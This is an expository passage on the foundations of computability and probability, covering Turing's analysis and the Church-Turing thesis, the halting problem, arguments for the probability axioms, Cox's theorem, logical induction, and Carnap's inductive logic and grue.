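One early definition of the computable functions, as the primitive recursive functions, turned out to be too narrow. A function is primitive recursive if one can build it from very simple functions by a few rules, the main one being to compute its value for n + 1 from its value for n. Multiplication is repeated addition, raising to a power is repeated multiplication, and the series continues. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) recall in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis* that for some time people thought these were all the computable functions. Then in 1928 Ackermann described a function whose first input determines how far along such a series to go. Anyone with enough time could compute it by rote, but it grows faster than every primitive recursive function, so it isn't primitive recursive.

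In 1934 Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined the wider class of general recursive functions, whose values one can derive from a set of equations by substitution. At Princeton, Alonzo Church had developed the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and one computes only by substituting an argument into a function's definition. The number 2, for example, is the function that applies another function twice. Church proposed to define "effectively calculable" as "definable in the lambda calculus".

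Gödel told Church that this definition was thoroughly unsatisfactory. He also doubted that his own recursive functions included everything computable, and suggested looking for axioms that express the generally accepted properties of calculation. His doubts were reasonable, because nothing about substitution rules shows that they cover everything a person could do by rote. Emil Post, an American logician, complained that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which made it easy to forget that it needed testing.

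### Turing's person with a pencil

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from what such a person does. The person writes symbols on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing thought that a single row of squares would do just as well, so he replaced the paper with a tape. He then went through the limits on the person and built a machine with corresponding limits:

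| Limit on the person | Turing's reason | Feature of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many kinds of symbol | With infinitely many, some would be almost exactly alike | A finite alphabet |
| Only so many squares in view at once | Nobody can tell at a glance whether two very long numerals are the same | One square in view at a time |
| Only short shifts of attention | Finding a distant square takes a search, which is several steps | Moves of one square left or right |
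| Finitely many states of mind | With infinitely many, the person would confuse some of them | A finite list of internal states |
| One change of symbol at a time | Larger changes are series of small ones | Writing only on the square in view |

The person can see several squares at once and the machine only one, but the machine can look at them in turn and use its states to keep track of what it has seen. The person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. A finite table can therefore contain all the machine's rules.

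Turing replaced states of mind, which might seem too mysterious to put in a table, with written notes. He imagined someone who does one step at a time, then leaves and forgets all about the work. Before leaving, this person writes a note with enough instructions to do the next step and write the next note. The notes do everything that the states of mind did, and they are just strings of symbols.

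Here is a machine with two states that adds 1 to a binary number. It starts in the state "seek" at the left end of the number.

- In "seek", if the square contains 0 or 1, move right. If it is blank, move left and switch to "carry".
- In "carry", if the square contains 1, change it to 0 and move left. If it contains 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

If the tape contains 11, the binary numeral for three, the run looks like this, with ">" marking the square in view and "_" a blank:

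```
seek    _ >1  1  _
seek    _  1 >1  _
seek    _  1  1 >_
carry   _  1 >1  _
carry   _ >1  0  _
carry  >_  0  0  _
stop   >1  0  0  _
```

The result is 100, or four. The state "carry" has the same job as the "carry the one" that children learn at school.

A machine's table is finite, so one can write it on a tape. Turing described a single universal machine that reads the table of any other machine and does what that machine would do. Modern computers do much the same when they run programs from memory.

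Gödel later called Turing's analysis correct beyond any doubt, and Church himself granted that Turing's definition made the match with the ordinary notion of computability immediately evident.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine will eventually stop or run forever. No machine can solve it for all machines. Suppose that a machine H could. Given the table of any machine M and the contents of M's tape, H would always stop with the right answer about whether M eventually stops.

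One could then use H to build another machine, D. Given the table of a machine M, D uses H to determine whether M would stop if its tape contained M's own table. If M would stop, D loops forever, and if M would run forever, D stops. So when D is given its own table, it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever, and it runs forever if H's answer is that D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

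Martin Davis formulated the problem this way in the 1950s. Turing had asked whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, and he used that problem to show that no machine can decide whether another machine ever prints a 0. This gave him a negative answer to the decision problem. For any machine, one can write a first-order formula that describes its rules and means roughly "a machine that starts like this and follows these rules will at some point print a 0". The formula is provable if and only if the machine does print a 0. A procedure that decided which formulas are provable would therefore decide which machines print a 0, which is impossible. Church had published the same answer a few months earlier, using the lambda calculus.

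Proof checking remains mechanical. A computer can also find a proof of every valid formula by going through all possible proofs in order. But for some invalid formulas the search never ends, and there is no general method for deciding when to give up. A countermodel would show that an argument is invalid, but some invalid arguments have only infinite countermodels. It is therefore sensible to require whoever puts forward an argument, whether a person or an AI system, to supply the proof as well.

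### Evidence that the definition is right

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can compute every function that a person can compute by a mechanical procedure. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow a machine's table of instructions with pencil and paper.

One kind of evidence for the thesis is that different definitions of computability agree. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda calculus and the general recursive equations yield the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines yield those functions too. Later definitions, and ordinary programming languages, have all turned out to be equivalent to these. Gödel was impressed that the concept did not depend on the choice of formal language, as provability and Tarski's definition of truth do.

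Kreisel was less impressed by the agreement between definitions, and asked what rules out a systematic error. Equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong. This is a good objection to relying on agreement alone, especially after the false start with primitive recursion. But the agreement is still some evidence, because the definitions came from quite different ideas, and people who make independent mistakes rarely reach the same wrong answer.

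Turing's analysis is better evidence because it explains why there should be no exceptions, though its details have weak points. Robin Gandy, Turing's former doctoral student, thought Turing had argued much too briefly that a tape can replace two-dimensional paper. Gödel later objected that the mind is always developing, so the number of its states might increase without limit. This may be true of mathematicians having new ideas, but it is less relevant to somebody following fixed instructions, because a procedure that requires a new idea from the person following it is not mechanical.

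Several people have tried to carry out Gödel's suggestion about axioms. In 1980 Gandy covered machines in which many parts work at once, assuming among other things that parts cannot be arbitrarily small and signals cannot travel arbitrarily fast. Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's analysis of the human computer into four axioms in 2008. Dershowitz and Gurevich, who wanted assumptions that do not depend on strings of symbols on paper, used these four:

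1. An algorithm determines a sequence of states for each input.
2. The states are mathematical structures, and it makes no difference which particular objects they are made of.
3. A fixed, finite description governs the change from each state to the next.
4. At the start, only operations that are undeniably computable are available.

For functions on numbers, they make the last assumption precise by allowing only basic arithmetic at the start. They then prove that every function computed this way is recursive, so a Turing machine can compute it.

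### Can anyone prove the Church-Turing thesis?

Kleene thought that nobody could prove the Church-Turing thesis, because it connects an exact notion with a vague one. Elliott Mendelson replied that everyone already accepts a proof of the easy half of the thesis, that a person can compute whatever a Turing machine can, even though that half also connects an exact notion with a vague one.

For the other half, Church argued that anyone who computes a value by rote could turn the work into a proof in some system of logic. He showed that in every system then known, every function that can be computed this way is recursive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* recounts that Church told a sceptical Polish logician that a counterexample would require "an utterly new principle of logic". Sieg objects that Church assumed that every step of such a proof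 is itself recursive, which is close to what he needed to show.

In 2013, Saul Kripke avoided this gap by arguing that a computation is a deduction from the instructions, and that first-order logic can express any such deduction. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the deduction then has a formal proof, which a Turing machine can find. The argument depends mostly on the claim about first-order logic, and that claim is itself about an informal notion.

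Dershowitz and Gurevich's result is similarly limited. It applies to procedures that satisfy their four assumptions, so someone still has to judge whether all mechanical procedures do. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, report the usual reply, that every mathematical proof starts from principles accepted without proof. Turing said that all arguments for his thesis were bound to be appeals to intuition. In 1954 he described a closely related claim as "between a theorem and a definition" and better suited to propaganda than to proof.

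Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, doubts that the informal concept was definite enough for the thesis to be simply true of it. He uses Friedrich Waismann's term "open texture" for words whose established use does not settle some new cases. "Mother" became such a word when one woman could provide the egg and another could carry the child. Shapiro argues that "computable" was open in at least two ways in the 1930s:

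- It was unclear whether a computation has to be feasible. Ackermann's function is computable by the modern definition, but the universe does not contain enough particles to work out its value for the inputs 5 and 5.
- It was unclear what to say about functions that have no value for some inputs. By the modern definition, a program for such a function may run forever on those inputs. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley objected in 2013 that it should stop and report that there is no value.

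The modern choice to allow missing values has a large advantage. If a definition allows only programs that always give an answer, and those programs can be listed mechanically, the definition leaves out at least one computable function. An example is the function that takes a number n, runs program n on the input n, and adds 1. No program on the list computes it, because it differs from each program n on the input n. Turing machines avoid this problem because some of them never stop. A machine on the list of all Turing machines does compute the function built this way, but that machine runs forever when given its own number.

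Gödel thought instead that the concept had been sharp all along, but that people did not perceive it clearly until Turing. Shapiro's account fits the feasibility case better, since a clerk in 1930 could reasonably have said that a calculation nobody could ever finish was not computable. But this dispute hardly affects how far one can rely on the definition. Once people agree to ignore limits on time and paper and to let programs run forever, Turing's argument leaves hardly any room for a rival definition. Smith similarly narrowed the notion of validity before applying Kreisel's squeezing argument.

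### What the definition leaves open

Turing's argument is about people who follow rules, but writers often cite the thesis as a limit on every possible machine or as proof that a computer could simulate the brain. A machine that took a minute over its first step, and half as long over each later step as over the one before, would finish infinitely many steps within two minutes. It could then solve the halting problem by running any Turing machine and seeing whether it stops. Such a machine is almost certainly impossible, but that conclusion has to come from physics because Turing's argument doesn't rule the machine out. Whether some other physical process could compute things that Turing machines can't is still an open question.

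The thesis also concerns which functions people can compute, not the methods they use. Someone can sort a pile of exams by name by repeatedly taking out the alphabetically first one, or by splitting the pile in two, sorting each half and merging them. The two methods produce the same result, but anyone would call them different algorithms. Translating a program into another language, by contrast, seems to leave its algorithm the same. There is no agreed line between changes that produce a new algorithm and changes that don't, and one can imagine turning the first sorting method into the second through edits so small that none seems to produce a new algorithm. Whether two programs compute the same function is at least exactly defined, though the undecidability of the halting problem implies that no program can always determine it.

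Computer scientists also have an exact definition of efficiency, though it fits the informal idea more loosely than Turing's definition fits the idea of a mechanical procedure. They commonly count a procedure as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. Wei Dai's comparison of mathematics with NP uses "quickly" in this sense. The definition is fruitful because an efficient procedure that uses other efficient procedures as its steps, a limited number of times, is normally efficient too. What counts as efficient also seems to depend little on the type of computer. In 2003 Andrew Yao stated the assumption behind this, that if any device can compute something in time T, a Turing machine can compute it in time T raised to some fixed power. Unlike Turing's thesis, this is a claim about physics,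 and quantum computers may be a counterexample.

The definition also classifies some procedures in ways that conflict with ordinary usage. A procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of n symbols counts as efficient, even though a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to process two symbols. One that takes 2 to the power n/1000 steps counts as inefficient, though it needs only about a thousand steps for 10,000 symbols. Theorists accept these mismatches, as Carnap's method of explication allows, because the procedures people use seldom behave like either example.

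## Degrees of belief: the probability axioms

Logic determines what follows from a set of premises, but people are rarely certain of their premises. A cook who wonders whether to boil lobsters alive may think it fairly likely that lobsters feel pain. Probability theory is the usual way to formalize this uncertainty. Mathematicians mostly agree on its rules, but philosophers still disagree about why anyone's beliefs should follow them.

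"Probability" has at least two meanings. One is long-run frequency. About 51 per cent of newborn babies are boys, whatever anyone believes. Another is credence, a degree of belief given as a number from 0 to 1, which depends on a person's evidence. A midwife who has seen a clear scan may have a credence of 0.99 that the next baby will be a girl. People can also have credences about questions that involve no long-run frequency, such as whether lobsters feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) also distinguishes the confidence a person has from the confidence that the evidence supports.

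In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability. Let Ω be the set of all possibilities, and let A and B be sets of possibilities.

1. P(A) ≥ 0. No probability is negative.
2. P(Ω) = 1. It is certain that one of the possibilities is the actual one.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

For a fair die, the probability of a 1 or a 2 is 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/3. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B). The probability of a 1 given that the number is odd is therefore 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is also 1/3. When philosophers apply the axioms to sentences instead of sets, axiom 2 becomes the requirement that every logical truth has probability 1.

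Frequencies obey these axioms automatically because they are fractions of a total, but people's credences can violate them. Someone can easily be 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and, when asked in different words, 60 per cent sure that it won't. We need an argument to show that anything is wrong with this.

### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy measured credences by bets. On this approach, Clara has a credence of 0.6 in rain if 60 cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't.

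Suppose Clara also has a credence of 0.6 in no rain. A bookmaker sells her one ticket on rain and one on no rain, for $1.20 in total. Exactly one will pay, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both her credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a bookmaker can construct one in a similar way against someone who violates any of the axioms.

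If Clara's credences obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at her own prices can lose her money in every possible case, as John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. Each such bet has an average gain of zero, weighted by her credences, so any finite set of them does too. A set that lost money in every possible case would have an average gain below zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses many objections. Clara can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek pointed out that her credences also make a sure gain possible, since a foolish customer could buy both tickets from her for $1.20. Finding each of two bets acceptable also doesn't commit anyone to taking both. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either bet but not $4 on the pair.

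These objections succeed against the claim that breaking the axioms costs money, but Ramsey's point was mainly about consistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, yet Clara values them at a total of $1.20 when they are offered one at a time. That is a fault in her valuations even if she never bets. This conclusion still depends on assuming that her credences fix her prices and that the values of separate bets add up, which is reasonable for small stakes.

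### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that does not depend on bets. It starts from the idea that a credence is better the closer it is to the truth, where the ideal is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A common measure of error is to square each distance from the ideal and add the squares:

| Credences in rain and in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it does not rain |
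|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

Clara can tell without looking at the sky that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate. Her two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square. The ideal point is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the credences that obey the axioms form the straight line between those corners. Clara's point is off the line, so moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both corners, by Pythagoras's theorem. In general, credences have an alternative that is more accurate whatever happens if and only if they break the axioms.

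The argument depends on how one measures error. With plain distances instead of squares, both rows of the table would have a total error of 1 whatever the weather, and Clara would have no reason to change. But plain distance is a poor measure because it favours exaggeration. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain would expect an error of 0.42 from a credence of 0.7 and 0.3 from a credence of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, the theorem holds for every continuous measure under which people whose credences obey the axioms expect their own credences to have the least error.

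Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different problem in 2012. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Some pairs of credences would be more accurate however the coin lands, but all of them change your credence in heads, which already matches your evidence. The natural correction is to lower your credence in tails to 0.3. This raises the squared error from 0.65 to 0.98 if the coin lands tails, but given the known chance it reduces the average error from 0.51 to 0.42. So the accuracy argument can show that something is wrong with your credences, but you may need the evidence to decide which one to change.

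The argument also assumes that credences do not influence the facts. It does not straightforwardly apply to a bank's customers, whose belief that the bank will fail can make it fail.

### Cox's theorem and its missing premise

Richard Cox, an American physicist, tried in 1946 to derive the rules of probability from common sense. Let Bel(A | B) be a number for how strongly someone believes A given B. Cox made two main assumptions:

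- Bel(not A | B) depends only on Bel(A | B).
- Bel(A and C | B) depends only on Bel(A | B) and Bel(C | A and B).

For example, how strongly you believe that a runner will start and finish a race depends on how strongly you believe that she will start and how strongly you believe that she will finish if she starts. Let F be the function that combines these two degrees of belief, as numbers, into the first. In ordinary probability theory, F is multiplication.

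People usually state Cox's theorem as the claim that, under some smoothness conditions, any such system is just probability on another scale, much as Fahrenheit is Celsius on another scale. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made the theorem a cornerstone of his book on probability, and in 1988 the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called it the strongest argument for using probability theory.

The proof relies on the equation F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Suppose x is your degree of belief that a runner will win a medal if she finishes, y that she will finish if she starts, and z that she will start if she enters. To work out how likely she is to win a medal if she enters, you can combine x with y first or y with z first, and the result should be the same. This shows only that the equation holds for numbers that occur together in such a chain. If there are finitely many possibilities, there are only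 finitely many chains, but the proof needs the equation to hold for all numbers between 0 and 1.

Jeff Paris, a British logician, noticed in 1994 that the proof needed more than its users had supposed. In 1999, Halpern, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that the gap was serious. His example has twelve possibilities and beliefs that are almost ordinary probabilities. The only difference is that, whenever the evidence leaves a certain three possibilities open, he moves a tiny amount δ of belief from one of them to another. The result is

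F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

These would have to be equal if the equation held everywhere. They can differ without contradiction because 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in a single chain. The beliefs satisfy both of Cox's assumptions, and F is smooth and increasing, but no change of scale turns the beliefs into probabilities.

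Cox's 1946 paper assumes that the equation holds for all numbers. Halpern at first thought that Cox had overlooked the problem, and corrected this in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. Cox left the assumption unstated in a later, more informal paper, and other authors presented the theorem without it. The original proof also needs a more complicated equation about negation, which Halpern found in only one other discussion, by Paris.

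Paris repaired the theorem by assuming that for any three numbers there is a chain of beliefs as close to them as you like. This requires infinitely many possibilities. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that his version therefore does not apply even to a roll of two dice. They instead require that the theory still work if the same event could happen again, which allows it to cover dice. Halpern suggested using the same F for every subject, so that the chains can come from many different finite problems.

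Halpern's suggestion seems fairly natural, since it would be odd to combine beliefs about races by one rule and beliefs about dice by another. But he notes that every version he knew of excludes beliefs with only a few levels, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". All of them also use a single number for each belief, so any two beliefs can be compared in strength, but someone might reasonably have no view on whether lobster pain is more or less likely than life on Mars.

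As with Anna's unstated rule about promises, a proof assistant would have rejected the proof until someone stated the missing premise, so no one would have had to rediscover it half a century later.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms constrain how your credences relate to one another, but they rarely determine what any one credence should be. They allow you to be 99.9 per cent sure that the moon is made of cheese, as long as you are 0.1 per cent sure that it isn't. De Finetti accepted this and added only a rule for learning. If you become certain of E and nothing more, your new credence in X should be your old P(X | E).

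Many people have wanted a rule for setting the prior, the credences a reasoner holds before taking in the evidence. An old proposal, the principle of indifference, gives equal probability to alternatives if you have no reason to favour any of them. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors. But suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and you know nothing else about them. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot?

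If you spread your credence evenly over side lengths from 0 to 1 foot, the probability that a cube's sides are at most half a foot long is 1/2. A cube with half-foot sides has faces of 1/4 of a square foot, so spreading your credence evenly over face areas from 0 to 1 square foot gives 1/4. Its volume is 1/8 of a cubic foot, so spreading your credence evenly over volumes from 0 to 1 cubic foot gives 1/8. Knowing that a worker sets the side length with a dial might be a reason to prefer 1/2, but then you would no longer be ignorant of how the cubes are made.

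Jaynes proposed that people should assign the same probabilities to any two problems about which they have the same knowledge. This rule gives a unique answer in some cases but not all. A similar difficulty arises in ethics. If you divide your credence equally between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, utilitarianism gets 1/2, but if you count three kinds of utilitarianism as separate theories, it gets 3/4. Other proposals derive the prior from the logical form of sentences or the length of computer programs.

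Priors matter less when there is plenty of evidence. Suppose a gauge sorts cubes into small and large, and is right 90 per cent of the time. If three independent readings are "small", a credence of 1/2 that the cube is small rises to 0.999 and a credence of 1/8 rises to 0.990. Many philosophical questions have no comparable source of evidence, so most of the initial disagreement remains.

Another dispute concerns the third axiom. Kolmogorov extended it to infinite lists of alternatives, a principle called countable additivity. This principle rules out a fair lottery over all the positive whole numbers, because the tickets' probabilities must add up to 1. If each ticket has probability 0, the total is 0, and if each has the same positive probability, the total is infinite. De Finetti thought such a lottery made sense and rejected the principle. There is a Dutch book argument for countable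 additivity, but it needs infinitely many bets, which nobody could settle.

### Logical omniscience

The probability axioms require every reasoner to be logically omniscient, that is, certain of every logical truth. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reviewers found a gap in it later that year, and Wiles repaired it in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help. A sensible mathematician's confidence in the theorem would have gone up, down and up again. But "if the axioms of set theory are true, then so is Fermat's Last Theorem" is a logical truth, so the probability axioms required a credence of 1 in it throughout.

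The arguments for the axioms apply here too. If the mathematician's credence in that sentence was 0.7, a bookmaker could buy a ticket on it for 70 cents and be sure to collect $1. A credence of 1 would also have been more accurate in every possible case. But the bookmaker could know the bet was safe only by knowing the theorem was true, and the mathematician had no good reason to be certain of it before anyone had a complete proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books suggests that a middling credence in an unproved logical truth can reflect a person's evidence better than certainty does.

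The rule for learning does not help, because if your credence in E is already 1, then P(X | E) equals P(X) and learning E changes nothing. A proof therefore never changes the credences of a reasoner who obeys the axioms. Frege's Basic Law V contradicts itself, so the axioms required him to give it a credence of 0 in 1893, nine years before Russell's letter. The axioms describe philosophers' reasoning poorly, because philosophers seldom have new observations and spend much of their time working out what follows from what they already believe.

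More computing power would not remove the problem. No program can give credence 1 to every logical truth of first-order logic and less than 1 to every other sentence. Such a program would decide which formulas are valid, and Church and Turing proved that no program can do that.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a more realistic standard, in which the possibilities are whatever the person has not yet ruled out. By this standard, Frege was free to believe Law V until Russell wrote to him. Richard Pettigrew used the idea in 2021 to study the accuracy of people who don't know all the logical facts. Under Hacking's standard, a proof can change someone's mind by eliminating possibilities. But the standard doesn't determine how confident they should be before seeing the proof, and sensible people are more confident of some unproved claims than others.

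### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, described a way to have changing credences about logical claims. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California. Their idea resembles a Dutch book argument, but with a stock market in place of the bookmaker:

1. A theorem prover publishes more proved sentences every day.
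2. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
3. The reasoner's credence in a sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share.
4. A trader is an efficient (polynomial-time) program that reads the prices and decides what to buy and sell.
5. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount.

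A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. Clara's guaranteed loss of 20 cents would not disqualify her, as long as she stopped making such mistakes before her losses grew too large.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Each day their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders and limits how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which their combined trades can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades change continuously with the prices.

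Many good properties follow because a reasoner without them would be exploitable. Suppose A implies B, but A costs 60 cents and B costs 50. A trader can sell A and buy B, gaining 10 cents at no risk because B pays whenever A does. If this gap kept coming back, the trader could win an unlimited amount. So in the limit, the price of A cannot exceed the price of B, and the prices obey the probability axioms.

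*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that a logical inductor also becomes confident in some theorems before its theorem prover proves them. Suppose an endless series of theorems is easy to write down, but the theorems take ever longer to prove. If their prices stayed around 90 cents, a trader could keep buying and earn 10 cents on each, so the prices of new theorems in the series must approach a dollar before the proofs are found. For remote digits of π, if no efficient trader can find a pattern, the credence that a given digit is 7 settles near 1/10 until the theorem prover works it out. Logical inductors also come to trust their future credences more than their present ones, as a person who expects to keep thinking does.

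These guarantees all concern the long run. One could replace the prices for the first million days with random numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor. So if a logical inductor gives a theorem a credence of 0.8 today, the criterion is no reason to think that 0.8 is sensible. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. And traders can correct bad prices only if the theorem prover eventually settles enough claims. It would never settle "promises made under pressure are not binding" unless somebody first gave it ethical axioms, and the dispute would then be about those axioms.

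Later work has addressed some of these limits. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions, for agents that repeatedly face choices they cannot fully calculate. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu worked on a problem closer to checking a single argument: finding an algorithm that takes a mathematical claim and some informal arguments about it, and revises its estimate sensibly as further arguments arrive. No candidate they knew of had all the properties they wanted, and they left open whether an algorithm could accept good informal arguments without also accepting bad ones.

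## Induction: Carnap's inductive logic and Solomonoff's universal prior

The probability axioms barely constrain the prior, and Rudolf Carnap thought logic could constrain it further. From 1942 until his death in 1970, he spent most of his time on an inductive logic meant to determine how far any evidence E supports any hypothesis H. "Every raven seen so far is black" does not entail that the next raven will be black, but Carnap thought it partly entails this, to a degree that anyone can calculate from the two statements. He called this number the degree of confirmation, and it equals 1 when E entails H in the ordinary sense.

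If this had worked, two people with the same evidence would have had no justification for different credences. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, mentions Ian Hacking's view that Leibniz wanted something similar. On this reading, Leibniz generally hoped only to find out which claims the data make most probable, not to prove them.

### Two marbles

Take a world that contains only two marbles, a and b, which can differ only in whether they are red. It has four complete descriptions, and Carnap's method starts by giving each of them a weight. Here are two ways to do it:

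| Complete description | Equal weight on descriptions | Equal weight on structures |
|---|---|---|
| a red, b red | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| a red, b not red | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| a not red, b red | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| a not red, b not red | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A structure, in Carnap's sense, specifies only how many marbles are red. The last column gives a probability of 1/3 to each structure (two red marbles, one or none) and splits the 1/3 for one red marble between the two ways it can happen.

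Suppose somebody sees that a is red, which rules out the bottom two rows. With equal weight on descriptions, the remaining rows have equal weight, so the probability that b is red is still 1/2. With equal weight on structures, the remaining rows have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so the probability that b is red rises to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

Equal weight on descriptions makes learning impossible, though it may look more neutral. In a world of a million marbles, someone who had seen 999,999 red ones would still give the last a probability of 1/2 of being red. Carnap rejected equal weight on descriptions for that reason. In 1950 he proposed equal weight on structures, but admitted that nothing in its definition made it compelling and that one could justify it only by studying its consequences. So even in a world this simple, the choice of weights depends on a judgment that people ought to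 learn from experience.

### The λ rule

In 1952 Carnap published a whole family of methods. Suppose that everything belongs to exactly one of k kinds, and that n_i of the n things observed so far belong to kind i. The probability that the next thing belongs to kind i is then

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where λ is a number from 0 to infinity that the user chooses. It works as if the user had already seen λ imaginary things, divided equally among the kinds. Suppose a gardener plants ten seeds of an unfamiliar plant and eight of them sprout. There are two kinds of seed, those that sprout and those that don't, so k = 2. The probability that the next seed sprouts depends on λ as follows:

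- With λ = 0 it is 0.8, the observed frequency.
- With λ = 2 it is 9/12, or 0.75. This is the same as equal weight on structures.
- With λ = 20 it is 18/30, or 0.6.
- As λ grows towards infinity it approaches 0.5, and the seeds make no difference.

A small λ lets a little evidence outweigh the starting point. With λ = 0, a gardener who had seen a single seed sprout would be certain that the next one will. The best value for prediction depends on the world: a small λ does well if all the seeds in a packet are alike, but a large one does better if each seed is like the toss of a fair coin. Carnap compared choosing λ to replacing a car or a saw that one is no longer happy with. But a method's past success gives someone a reason to keep using it only if they already trust some form of induction.

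Carnap derived the rule from a few conditions. The probabilities must not depend on which individual things one has seen, and must treat all kinds alike at the start. The probability for kind i must also depend only on n and n_i. The English logician W. E. Johnson had used the same conditions earlier, and statisticians call the last one Johnson's sufficientness postulate. When there are only two kinds, this postulate rules nothing out, so Carnap had to assume instead that the probability increases linearly with n_i.

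*The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) points out that Johnson's postulate makes information about other kinds irrelevant to the probability of a given kind. Suppose a visitor sorts birds into dark blue, light blue and red, and the first twenty are all dark blue. The postulate gives light blue and red the same probability for the next bird, though many people would consider light blue more likely.

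### Laws with probability zero

With λ = 2, the probability that the first N ravens are all black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × N/(N + 1), which equals 1/(N + 1). This approaches zero as N grows, so the law that all of infinitely many ravens are black has probability zero. Its probability is still zero after we observe a million black ravens, because infinitely many remain unobserved.

Carnap replied that people who use a law need it to hold only in the next instance. After a million observed ravens, all black, the probability that the next one is black is about 0.999999, and he called this the instance confirmation of the law. That is enough for someone about to cross a bridge, who needs the laws of mechanics to hold for that bridge today, but it is less satisfactory for a physicist who thinks the evidence supports the law itself.

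In 1966 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka showed how to give laws a positive probability from the start. In a simple version, "all ravens are black" gets 1/10 and the λ rule with λ = 2 gets the other 9/10. The λ rule gives a run of 99 black ravens a probability of only 1/100, so after such a run the law's probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92. A single white raven would reduce it to zero. This solves the problem, but the user has to choose the 1/10 as well as λ. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the statistician Sandy Zabell showed in 1996 that removing one part of Johnson's postulate is enough to allow laws a positive probability, and that Carnap could have done this at the time.

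### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a problem that no choice of λ can fix. An emerald counts as grue if somebody examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If people have examined 98 emeralds and all were green, then all 98 were also grue.

With λ = 2 and the kinds "green" and "not green", the rule gives a probability of 99/100 that the first emerald examined after 2100 will be green. With the kinds "grue" and "not grue", it gives a probability of 99/100 that the same emerald will be grue, which for that emerald means blue. Both calculations use the same evidence and the same rule, and a proof assistant would accept either.

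Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. This was his reply to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, "green" means grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" mentions a date.

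Carnap answered that inductive logic applies only after someone has chosen a language, and that the language's basic predicates should be purely qualitative, with no reference to times or places. This policy is sensible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that he had always held that confirmation is relative to a language. But someone has to decide which predicates are qualitative before the logic can be applied, and this decision determines which predictions follow.

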